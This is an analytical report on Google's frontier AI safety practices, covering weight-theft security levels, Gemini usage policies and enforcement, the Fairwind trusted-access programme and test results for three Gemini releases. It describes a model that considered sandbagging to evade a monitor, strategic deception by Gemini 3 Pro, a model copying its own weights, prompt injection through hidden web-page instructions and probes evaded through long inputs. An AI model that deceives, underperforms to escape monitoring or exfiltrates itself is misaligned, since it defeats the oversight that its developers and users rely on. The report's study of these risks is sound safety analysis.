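The six elements describe how to organise security but don't specify how strong it must be. Two companies could follow all six even if one could stop only amateur attackers and the other could stop an organised criminal group.

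SAIF also has a risk map, which shows security staff where each threat to an AI system arises. In SAIF 2.0, Google extended the map to AI agents and added guidance on their risks and the controls that reduce them. Agents need extra protection because they act on what they read. A web page might contain hidden instructions to forward a user's emails, and an agent with access to the inbox could carry them out. In Chrome, Google restricts its agent to data related to the task and checks each page for such instructions.

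Google gave the data behind the risk map to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group it helped found. The coalition is using the data in its own risk map, which gives companies a common vocabulary for vulnerabilities. Suppliers and customers can then discuss the same threat more easily, but the map does not test the security of either.

### Weight theft and the RAND levels

Weight theft, which Google calls exfiltration, is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights. Google has no way to recall a stolen copy, and a thief with enough computing power can run it on private machines, where Google can't monitor its use or close an abusive account. The thief can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Google DeepMind gives this loss of safeguards as the reason for protecting the weights of any model that has reached a misuse CCL.

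According to version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google protects model weights through SAIF and its company-wide security infrastructure. Google specifies how strong those protections should be using levels from a RAND report, in which higher levels are meant to stop more capable attackers.

Google added "Security Level 2+" to the scale. It starts from RAND's level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures may include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, simulated attacks by skilled adversaries and round-the-clock incident response.

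Version 3.1 raised the recommendation to this level for three of the five CCLs (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). The table gives the level for each CCL and Google's reason for it.

| CCL | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
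| Cyber attacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and society can adapt after a theft |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | The harm develops more slowly, and social defences can limit it |
| Acceleration of AI research | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models, though the weights are less useful without the systems around them |
| Automation of AI research | 4 | A thief could quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities, so high costs are justified |

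Google's reasoning about weapons has a weakness, because the people who steal a model's weights may not be the people who use them. A skilled criminal group could steal the weights and publish them, which would give the model to people who could never have broken into Google themselves.

Google also knowingly accepts a risk in its cyber recommendation. It acknowledges that well-resourced states may want such a model, yet recommends a security level whose extra measures are aimed at non-state attackers. It argues that stronger security would hold back innovation too much, given that defenders can adapt to a theft. But defenders can adapt more easily if they know about the theft, and copying by an insider might go unnoticed for months.

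Google describes each security level as the minimum that the whole frontier AI field should apply, and says its own security may often exceed it. Google can also accept weaker protection, for example if it matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities.

### An insider with a copy of the weights

Suppose Larch, the invented model from the first section, has reached the cyber CCL. An engineer who maintains its storage decides to sell a copy. The engineer has a valid password and often opens the files for work, so a single login looks normal.

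The weights take up one terabyte. Sending a copy out of the building at 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours, which would give Google a chance to notice an unusual transfer. The engineer might also carry the file out on a disk.

| Question | Where to find the answer | Answer for Larch |
|---|---|---|
| How strong should the protection be? | Frontier Safety Framework, using RAND's levels | Security Level 2+, including measures against insiders |
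| How does Google provide it? | SAIF and Google's common security infrastructure | Access controls, monitoring and incident response |
| Is the protection strong enough in practice? | Security tests, incident records or an outside audit | Neither framework contains these results |

Google's example measures for level 2+ would help it hire trustworthy staff and catch those who turn out not to be. Ensuring that nobody can open the weights alone would be a more direct way to stop this engineer. Google DeepMind mentions extra measures against "unilateral access" and data exfiltration at level 3. It does not list them among the additions for level 2+, though Google might use both to protect Larch anyway.

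Google considers its ordinary staff controls sufficient to stop employees from misusing a model, but not from stealing its weights. An employee who steals the weights can give the model to anyone, so level 2+ adds protection against insiders.

Once Google finds that Larch has reached the CCL, it needs adequate security to continue developing the model as well as to release it. But the engineer could copy the weights after training ends and before the testers finish their assessment. Google says it applies protections before a model reaches a threshold "where appropriate", so Larch's security during that period would depend on Google's ordinary practices and on how early it expected the model to become dangerous.

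Version 3.1 also leaves unclear how far the safety case for Larch would have to cover theft. It ties safety cases to Google's assessment of deployment safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring, and treats the security of the weights as a separate condition. But its definition of misuse includes harm from stolen models, so the safety case could reasonably discuss theft. It should, because a thief would avoid the monitoring and could train away the refusals that the rest of the case relies on.

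The insider could also be Larch itself. Google DeepMind says its security measures protect against a model that tries to copy its own weights to another computer. Background checks would not help against such a model, but limiting its access and monitoring its actions could. Google therefore has reason to apply SAIF's guidance on agents to its internal use of AI as well as to its products. The danger is greatest when a model helps build the company's internal security systems, which Google classes as a high-risk internal deployment. Google concedes that RAND did not design its security levels specifically for risks from AI research and misalignment, but considers them the most useful reference available.

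### From good practice to evidence

Following good security practices does not by itself show that a company could stop a particular attacker. To provide assurance, the company needs evidence that its protections are as strong as intended, preferably evidence that others can check.

Google DeepMind states that Google's security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and that Google makes improvements based on the results. The framework does not include those results or set a score that the tests must reach.

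In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gives more detail about the measures, listing access management, physical security, simulated attacks, protection of staff devices, stronger infrastructure, rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, and threat detection and response. The list takes up one paragraph of the 25-page report and includes no RAND level or test results, whereas the report does give the number of cyber challenges the model solved.

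Gemini 3 Pro had not reached a CCL, so Google did not have to show that its weights met level 2+. Still, naming a practice, as the list does, does not show how well it works. Two companies can both have "threat detection" even if one notices a large transfer of data in five minutes and the other takes a month. Larch's engineer would probably succeed only at the second company.

RAND's report includes general goals and principles, as well as benchmarks, which are concrete security measures for each level. Google DeepMind adopts the goals and principles but not the benchmarks, although the benchmarks could make the comparison more exact. When Google refers to level 3, for example, it means security "generally aligned" with RAND's level 3, and does not promise to apply every measure RAND lists there.

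Google supports this choice by citing RAND's caveat that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". RAND offers them as information for security teams, who should use their own judgement. Google also expects the measures needed for each level to change substantially because AI security is still being actively researched. A fixed list could soon omit an important defence or require one that is no longer very useful.

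These are good reasons not to treat the benchmarks as a complete checklist, but weaker reasons to leave them out of the framework altogether, since RAND also wrote that the benchmarks should "inform security teams' decisions". Google could compare its protections with the benchmarks and explain any important differences, including any case where it used a better measure than the one RAND suggested.

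Even a realistic test can be hard to interpret without benchmarks or a substitute for them. Suppose Google asks a team to play Larch's engineer in 20 attempted thefts. The controls stop 17, but in the other three the whole file gets out before anyone responds. Google would learn where to strengthen its defences. It would still have to decide for itself whether the result met level 2+, because the framework has no minimum success rate for protection against insiders.

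Outside scrutiny can help protect model weights if it covers the risk of theft. Google works with independent evaluators such as Apollo Research, which it says help stress test its models in areas "from cyber to harmful manipulation". These tests can show that a model is good at hacking or deception, but they don't measure how easily someone could steal it. Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, launched in 2025, is more relevant because it pays outside researchers to find security flaws, including ways to extract data. However, those researchers don't have an engineer's password or access to the storage, so their findings are less useful for judging the risk from insiders.

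General security certificates have a similar limit. Certification under ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used international standard, shows that an organisation has a system for managing information security, but not that a particular model's weights meet level 2+. RAND's levels are not a certification scheme, so an auditor and Google would first have to agree on which measures and tests to use.

An audit of these protections could examine who can open the weights, stage thefts by insiders and measure how quickly staff respond. Google would have good reason to keep the details secret, since they would help a real thief. The auditor could still publish the security level tested, the date, the systems covered and whether the protections passed.

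## Usage policies and content rules for Gemini

Most people who might misuse Gemini could not steal its weights and would instead use it through Google's apps and cloud services, where Google can set conditions, train the model to refuse requests and restrict accounts.

The Prohibited Use Policy sets out what users may not do with Google's generative AI. Separate guidelines for the Gemini app describe what the model should avoid producing. The Frontier Safety Framework concerns what a model can do, regardless of who is using it.

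A user can break the usage policy without the model breaking its content guidelines, and the reverse can also happen. Someone who tries to get a phishing email out of Gemini is misusing it even if Gemini refuses. If Gemini answers an innocent medical question with a dangerously wrong dose, it has fallen short of the guidelines even though the user has done nothing wrong. Neither event means that the model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

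### What users may not do

Google's first version of the policy, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), dates from 14 March 2023. The current one, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), dates from 17 December 2024. It applies to the products and services that refer to it, and it has four groups of prohibitions:

- **Dangerous or illegal activities.** These include content that relates to child sexual abuse or that facilitates terrorism, self-harm, non-consensual intimate imagery or the making of illegal substances. Users also may not track people without their consent.
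- **Attacks on security.** Users may not generate spam, phishing or malware, disrupt anyone's infrastructure, or get round safety filters.
- **Sexually explicit, violent, hateful or harmful content.** This group includes harassment and incitement to violence.
- **Misinformation and misrepresentation.** Users may not commit fraud. They also may not impersonate people, make misleading claims about elections or health, or pass off AI content as wholly human work, if they do so "in order to deceive".

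Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it had simplified the policy's wording and given clearer examples, without adding new policies or changing enforcement.

Some prohibitions are conditional. For example, users may not let AI make decisions "without human supervision" that materially harm people's rights in fields such as employment, healthcare and housing. A landlord could therefore use Gemini to reject tenants if a person supervised it, and Google does not specify how close that supervision must be.

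Google may make exceptions to any part of the policy for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". The public-benefit exception resembles the balancing test in the 2025 AI Principles. The policy has no procedure for requesting an exception, so a user with a good reason can't be sure in advance that Google will accept it.

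### What Gemini should not produce

Google made its rules for the chatbot's answers public in July 2024, as Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reported. The current text, Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, has no date. Its wording on child safety and dangerous activities matches Google's September 2024 text. There are six categories of output to avoid:

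1. threats to child safety;
2. dangerous activities, including instructions for suicide and guides for building weapons;
3. gratuitous violence and gore, whether real or fictional;
4. harmful factual inaccuracies, such as medical information that conflicts with scientific consensus;
5. harassment, incitement and discrimination;
6. sexually explicit material.

The fourth category covers the model's mistakes, so it has no close equivalent in the Prohibited Use Policy. Google adds that "context matters" and that it considers educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. For example, a nurse who asks about the signs of an overdose should get an answer, even though the same facts might help someone cause one.

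In the guidelines, Google "aspire[s]" to have Gemini avoid these outputs, but it warns that Gemini may sometimes produce them anyway, especially in response to challenging prompts. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so an acceptable answer in a test does not guarantee that the next one will be acceptable.

Google also places restrictions on the app that none of the six categories would require. In 2024, for example, it told Axios that Gemini should decline to answer when asked whom to vote for in the next US presidential election, and should refer the person to Google Search.

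### Terms for developers and cloud customers

Developers who build on the Gemini API accept more terms than people who use the app. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring* page, developers agree to the guidelines on that page, the API's additional terms of service and the Prohibited Use Policy.

Cloud customers can also choose some of the content rules. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes a general safety net consisting of the default model and filters that customers cannot configure. Customers can add content filters and set the threshold for each common type of harm. They can also write system instructions (standing directions to the model) and use a second Gemini model to check difficult cases. A school might set strict thresholds, while a publisher of crime novels might allow more violence than the Gemini app does.

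Customers know their own users, so this flexibility is sensible for violence or bad language. It would be a poor safeguard against help with weapons, because the customer could be the person seeking that help. Most customers can't turn off the fixed filters, although The Next Web reported that the Pentagon can ask Google to adjust Gemini's safety settings.

### Enforcement, from training to appeals

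Google starts enforcing its content rules during training. According to its February 2026 progress report, it uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning to make models follow its content safety policies. Outside the model, it then adds filters that block harmful output and conditional system instructions that steer the model away from producing it.

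Gemini 4 Argon has three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks, according to Colantuoni's *Gemini 4 Argon: protezioni contro usi illeciti del modello* (2026), which summarises in Italian Google's post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google first analyses the request and the conversation around it. Internal components then look for dangerous inputs that appear harmless. Finally, a monitor follows the model's reasoning and can stop the conversation.

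The internal components may be activation probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal signals as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing designs worked less well when inputs went from short to long. An attacker could therefore evade them by hiding a dangerous request in a long document or conversation. The paper proposes new designs to handle longer inputs.

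After release, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse. On the Gemini API, software scans for violations first, and reviewers can check a project manually if suspicious activity continues. Google also uses activity logs, user feedback and reports on social media.

If Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product or by email, according to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement. After repeated violations, Google may restrict the user's access to the AI product, their Google account or both. Google doesn't say how many violations lead to a restriction. A user who thinks the restriction is a mistake can appeal through a link in the notice.

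Most of these steps also appear among the example safeguards in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework.

| Step | Deployment mitigation under the framework? |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Yes, as safety post-training |
| Filters, probes and other real-time checks | Yes, where they detect jailbreaks or monitor use; Google does not list filters by name |
| Monitoring after release | Yes |
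| Account restrictions | Yes, as account moderation |
| Identity checks | Yes, as user verification |
| Appeals | No; they protect users from wrongful restrictions |

Google DeepMind notes that it also uses these measures on models that couldn't pose a severe risk. Google must produce more evidence for the riskier models. It can train a weak model to refuse requests for malware without showing that the refusals would stop a determined criminal, but it needs a safety case for a model at a misuse CCL.

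Google publishes little that would help outsiders judge how it enforces its rules against users. It does not appear to publish how many users it warns, how many accounts it restricts or how many appeals succeed. According to its progress report, its Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, in which specialists tried to misuse Google's systems. That figure does not show how many serious failures the team found.

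Even complete figures would be hard to interpret. If Google restricted twice as many accounts this year as last year, misuse might have doubled, or Google might have become better at finding it. The share of violations that Google misses would be more useful, but the company would have to estimate it, for example by having testers break the rules on purpose and counting how often it catches them.

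### A request for help with a biological weapon

A user who asks Gemini for help making a biological weapon breaks the Prohibited Use Policy, which covers terrorism, violence and illegal activities. An answer with practical instructions would break the app guidelines, which cover guides for building weapons. Both rules apply even if the model is not capable enough in biology to give instructions that work.

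Under the framework, the response depends on how much such a person would gain from the model, because the same request is likely to have very different consequences at different capability levels. If the model is below both the Tracked Capability Level (TCL) and the CCL for these weapons, Google can accept the severe risk without relying on refusals. If the model has reached either level, Google must judge the safeguards adequate before external release.

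Now suppose the user hides the purpose and asks 40 questions over several weeks, each of which could come from a biology student. The user is still breaking the Prohibited Use Policy, but Google has to infer this from the pattern of questions. The guidelines might permit each answer, because they describe outputs and allow for education. Google's frontier testers could detect the danger if they measured what someone could achieve with all 40 answers together.

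Account restrictions help against a persistent attacker. Suppose, hypothetically, that the safeguards stop 99.5% of openly dangerous requests and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If Google restricts the account after 10 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. One answer would rarely be enough to build a weapon. However, the attacker could open more accounts, so restrictions work much better with identity checks.

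Google could reduce the risk further by making Gemini refuse more questions about biology. According to Colantuoni, Argon already blocks more prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than earlier models did. But a stricter model may also refuse vaccine researchers, whose questions can look much like an attacker's.

### A distressed teenager

Serious harm can occur without a dangerous capability or a malicious user. Suppose a lonely 15-year-old talks to Gemini every night for two months about feeling hopeless, but never asks for a way to self-harm. Gemini's replies are warm and agreeable, and the teenager gradually stops confiding in anyone else.

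The Prohibited Use Policy is almost no help, because the teenager isn't misusing the product. A request for a method of self-harm would fall under the policy, but a warning or a restricted account would be a poor response to someone in a crisis. Google's enforcement page does not describe a different procedure for such users.

The app guidelines are more useful. Gemini should not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or encourage dangerous activities. But these rules cover outputs, and in this case every reply might be acceptable by itself. None of the six categories covers emotional dependence, or a chatbot that reinforces a user's despair by agreeing too readily.

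The CCL for harmful manipulation is the closest threshold in the framework, but it concerns misuse, and nobody is using Gemini against the teenager. The CCL also requires the expected harm to be severe in scale, and Google has no TCL for manipulation that would cover smaller harms.

Small harms can add up. If two million distressed teenagers used a chatbot and it made one in a thousand seriously worse, it would harm 2,000 people. Google could reasonably call that severe, but it would still not fit the company's definition of misuse, since no threat actor caused it. The framework's other risk category, AI research and misalignment, is about losing control of AI, so it does not fit either.

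The teenager's protection therefore depends on Google's ordinary rules and reviews. In 2023, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* required users to be at least 18. Google now serves younger users and says in its progress report that it enforces "heightened protocols and mitigations" for them, but the report gives no details. Google also reports that Gemini 3 is less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. This could help a teenager who needs to hear disagreement, though Google does not say how the model behaves after two months of conversation.

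Google's other measures address the problem less directly. Google tells users in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* not to rely on Gemini for medical or other professional advice, but this teenager wants company rather than a diagnosis. Google has also partnered with the Wellcome Trust, a large charity, to fund research on AI for treating anxiety, depression and psychosis. That research may improve treatments without making an ordinary chatbot safer.

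A product reviewer could ask for tests that simulate weeks of conversation with a vulnerable user whose condition worsens, and check whether Gemini detects the decline and encourages the user to talk to someone they trust. Google would also need to decide what its staff should do when monitoring reveals such a conversation, because a system designed to catch abusive accounts will not necessarily help a vulnerable user.

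### Trusted access and the Fairwind Program

Cyber security poses the same difficulty as vaccine research, because defenders and attackers often need the same help. An analyst studying captured malware has to ask how it works, and a tester may need to exploit a flaw to prove it is real. If Google refuses this help to everyone, it frustrates defenders, but giving it to everyone also assists criminals.

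Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities that Google denies to everyone else. Google launched its Fairwind Program for this purpose on 2 September 2026. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reported more than 650 partners. Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms, because attacks on them would harm many other people.

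Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Partners may use the models for defence and academic research, including authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis. Partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. They must track what those employees do and use phishing-resistant logins, and they must not share or resell access.

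The Prohibited Use Policy has a single rule against content that facilitates malware. With Fairwind, what Google allows in practice depends on who is asking:

| User | Access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Argon with cyber safeguards | Prohibited Use Policy |
| Any Google Cloud customer | CodeMender, Google's code-repair agent, with publicly available models | Ordinary cloud terms |
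| Fairwind partners | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber with CodeMender and, for selected defenders, Argon without cyber guardrails | Vetting, defensive or research purpose, limits on staff access |
| Google's internal teams | Argon without cyber guardrails | Google's own staff controls |

Zorz reported that Google planned to give its own teams the same version of Argon, without safeguards, that the selected defenders got. The public got the model with safeguards about two weeks after those defenders, and Google widened access to the Fairwind programme at the same time.

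The head start is meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers can exploit the new capabilities. Flynn writes that CodeMender can produce verified patches in minutes, while manual repairs took weeks. If so, two weeks could be enough to fix many flaws, although a hospital may need longer to install the patches on machines it can't easily switch off.

Fairwind also shifts some responsibility for safety to Google's partners, because Google vets the organisations but each organisation chooses and watches its own staff. If 650 partners each gave access to 20 people, 13,000 people could use the restricted models. A phishing-resistant login would stop many outsiders from taking over their accounts, but it would not stop a dishonest employee from misusing the models. Tracking might catch that employee, but perhaps only after an attack.

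Google can reasonably count this vetting as a safeguard under the framework if it also accounts for the safeguards it has removed. A vetted user is less likely to attack a hospital than a random member of the public, but can do more damage using a model without them.

Biologists could benefit from a similar programme. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends trusted access, with identity checks, for powerful biological models that could also help attackers. Some developers leave dangerous data out of a model's training, but GovAI warns that a capable coding agent can fine-tune the model to recover some of the missing abilities. Identity checks would add protection that does not depend on the model lacking those abilities.

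A biology programme would need stricter conditions than Fairwind. Software companies can often patch a flaw after a leak, but Google DeepMind acknowledges in the framework that defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are hard to build. A vaccine laboratory might therefore get help with one approved project, with a second person checking sensitive requests, but the model would keep its biological safeguards.

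## How the layers worked in three Gemini releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon under three successive editions of the Frontier Safety Framework. The table gives the main dates. Some come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists when the company published or last updated each model's card.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
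| First outside access | 25 March 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 30 September 2026, selected cyber defenders |
| Public access | 25 March 2025, experimental version | 18 November 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Model card | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Results of the frontier tests | By 9 May 2025, in the updated card | November 2025, in a separate report | October 2026, in the Safety & Security Report |
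| Edition of the framework | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Most serious finding | Cyber alert threshold reached | Cyber alert threshold reached | Biological and cyber CCLs not ruled out, according to press accounts |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published a card.

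Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. In it, Google promised a further report on dangerous capabilities, "coming soon". By 9 May, 45 days after the release, Google had added its results on those capabilities to the card.

The delay led a group of UK parliamentarians to accuse Google, in an open letter in August 2025, of breaking a commitment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune reported that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had committed to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments and their outcomes. Google replied to the accusation that it was meeting its public commitments.

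The complaint is stronger if judged by the commitment's purpose than by its wording. Fortune's summary mentions no deadline, so Google could publish six weeks late and still claim to have kept the commitment. But during those six weeks, people used and built on the model without any public results for weapons or cyber attacks.

It is also unclear whether Google had finished the framework's tests by 25 March. The spokesperson mentioned development tests and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the model team carry out, but did not mention the tests for Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). In the 9 May edition of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL.

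That reasoning relies on the alert thresholds, which are meant to warn of a CCL before the next round of tests. By this logic, Google could release Gemini 2.5 based on Gemini 2.0's results and test it afterwards. The method works only if capabilities rise fairly smoothly from one model to the next. Version 3.1 of the framework generally requires the full assessment before release.

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro against seven CCLs and found that it had reached none. The cyber tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden data. On a new set of these, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, which are at the level of an experienced professional.

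The model passed the alert threshold for helping attackers in these tests, and Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the CCL. Google began a response plan, with more frequent tests and faster work on mitigations. It also repeated some of the cyber tests on the version it released in May, which again solved 4 of the 12 hard tasks. In every other domain, Google relied on the March results.

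Google's experts found the model's answers about weapons accurate and detailed, but it did not consistently get a user through the hardest stages. The model solved 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 tests of situational awareness.

The results for AI research are harder to interpret because Google reported two very different averages. It tested the model on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that take a person several hours. Google wrote that the model averaged "roughly 10-30%" of expert performance, but it also reported an average score of 0.73, where 1 is a good human solution. The higher figure was recalculated with a method from the evaluation group METR that mostly keeps the best of many attempts. So the model probably performed far below an expert in a typical attempt and much closer to one in its best attempts.

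Google also wrote in the card that its evaluations aligned with the AI Principles, and it listed six kinds of content that Gemini should not produce. In automated tests, the May version broke the content rules for text 8.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's mitigations included filtering the training data, further training and safety filters in its products.

The company concluded that the model was "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm" because it had reached no CCL. It said Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions, but did not publish the council's reasons.

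Google DeepMind had also published a safety case that might have helped explain those reasons. Outside reviewers who compared it with the framework and the model card could not tell whether Google had used it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research. Version 2.0 of the framework did not require a safety case for this model because the model was below every CCL.

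### Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro and its safety documents together in November 2025. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gave more information than earlier cards, and Google moved the frontier safety results to a separate 25-page report. Google DeepMind found that the model had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL) but had passed the cyber alert threshold, as its predecessor had.

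| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cyber tasks | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Simulated attacks from start to finish | None reported | 0 of 13 |
| Situational awareness | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Stealth | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |

Google counts a cyber task as solved if the model succeeds at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. With that many attempts, a model with a 2% chance of success on each one has about a 78% chance of solving the task. This is a sensible standard for an early warning, because a real attacker can also try again. On two of the 11 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts counted both as solved because they concluded from the transcripts that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcut.

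The two columns are not strictly comparable. Gemini 3 Pro had better tools, including web search, but fewer attempts than the 100 Google reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's own figure for the earlier models is 6 of 12, which may be the score of a stronger version of Gemini 2.5.

Google's main evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was below the cyber CCL is that the model completed none of the 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. This is good evidence that it could not carry out such an attack alone, but the CCL concerns how much the model helps people.

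Suppose an attack has four stages, each costing a criminal group $25,000 in expert time. A model that can do three of them cuts the cost from $100,000 to $25,000, yet it scores zero for completing the attack. Google had made a similar point in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, noting that a model could still help people work faster on parts of an attack that some of its older tests did not cover.

The 12 hard tasks are closer to what the CCL describes, because each tests a single skill that is a bottleneck for attackers. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them. Google DeepMind didn't say how many stages of the longer attacks the model completed. It called those results preliminary and hoped to publish more later.

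**A revised threshold for weapons.** Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model that spends longer reasoning, had passed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CCL, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert threshold, even though it beat Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA and did about as well on questions about virology.

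The threshold had changed in the meantime. Version 3.0 of the framework defined the CCL by the extra real-world harm to expect, an approach Google considers "more appropriately calibrated". The evidence gives this some support. Experts who tried to get help with an attack found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time on public information and lacked the detail a beginner would need. However, Google does not say whether the model would have crossed the old threshold. When a company revises a threshold that one of its models has crossed, outsiders need results under both the old and new versions to tell whether a later model is safer or the threshold is higher.

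The cyber CCL changed in the same way. Under version 2.0, a model reached it if it could cut an attacker's costs to a tenth or less. In version 3.0, Google replaced that figure with "sufficient uplift" for severe harm, which is closer to what matters but much harder for anyone outside Google to check.

**Manipulation.** Google recruited 610 people online. Some talked to a chatbot and others read flashcards with arguments on the same topic. Google then measured changes in their opinions and in their willingness to donate money or sign a petition.

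When Google told the models to persuade and gave them manipulative techniques, both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed people's minds more than the flashcards did on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the difference between the two models' effects was not statistically significant. The study covered one conversation per person, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a chatbot that someone consults every day for months.

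**Deception.** Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's staff accepted that this might affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was too poor at stealth and situational awareness.

That argument depends on the model showing its real ability in tests. In several transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one, where its task was to evade a monitor, it considered "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming) so that the monitor would not stop it, but decided against it. Google found no case in which the model had underperformed to look safe. This is reassuring, although a model that sandbagged well would leave few signs. Google also had no explicit rule at the time for how much misalignment risk it would accept.

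**Outside testers.** Panoplia Laboratories is the only outside tester Google names in the report. It ran a randomised trial of whether novices do laboratory work relevant to a biological threat better with AI models than with the internet alone. The trial is valuable because it measures what people can do in a laboratory, which a biology quiz can't measure. But it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google gives no figures from it.

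Google calls the other testers "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell who they were or how many took part. Their work included about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and tests of whether the model could sabotage AI research. Google's main conclusion is that the outside findings agreed with its own. Readers would have more reason to trust that conclusion if they could check it with the testers.

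**Mitigations and approval.** Google trained Gemini 3 Pro to refuse concrete help with an attack but to answer questions that are abstract or that a textbook would cover. The company also used filters and further training, and asked internal and external teams to try to defeat these safeguards. It judged that the cyber mitigations "substantially reduce the risk posed", but published no figure for how often they worked.

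Google judged the model acceptable to release because it had reached no CCL. It wrote that it had approved the launch through its "internal decision making processes", a less specific description than six months earlier, when it had named the council.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon", according to Kavukcuoglu. At first, only selected defenders in the Fairwind Program got it. Google's example of the benefit was a critical vulnerability that Argon had found in software that hospitals use worldwide, according to Kovacs.

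On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced that Google was opening the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Dragan and Popa published their account of its safety two hours later, so the public got the model and the safety documents on the same day. The defenders seem to have used Argon without its cyber guardrails for up to 13 days before Google published its findings, though Google may have briefed them privately.

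According to press accounts, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached its biological and cyber CCLs, and the model solved all 12 simulated attacks. When Google DeepMind compares a model with a CCL, it allows a margin for errors in its tests and threat models. If the evidence is inconclusive, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly. The finding therefore means that Google could no longer show that Argon was below the thresholds, not that it had shown Argon was above them.

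The 12 simulated attacks are separate from the 12 hard tasks, which tested single skills and of which Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. If the simulated attacks resemble the 13 longer attacks that Gemini 3 Pro failed, Google's best model went from completing none of the attacks in such a test to completing all of them in less than a year.

Google released the two earlier models because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm. After a finding like this, it would need a safety case for Argon based on safeguards instead.

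The structure of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* fits this change. Google assesses Argon's capabilities in each misuse domain, then describes its safeguard testing in a separate chapter, with one part on the safeguards' coverage and another on their resistance to jailbreaks. Both parts deal with cyber attacks and with CBRN or chemical and biological harm, and neither has a section on manipulation. That is consistent with the press accounts, in which the biological and cyber CCLs were the ones in doubt.

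The chapters on misuse have most of the parts that a safety case needs: the threats, the model's capabilities, the safeguards, attempts to defeat them and a conclusion, though none of the headings mentions a safety case or residual risk. Google may regard the report as a public version of its safety case, or it may have given its reviewers a different document. The difference matters because test results alone are not a judgement that the residual risk is acceptable.

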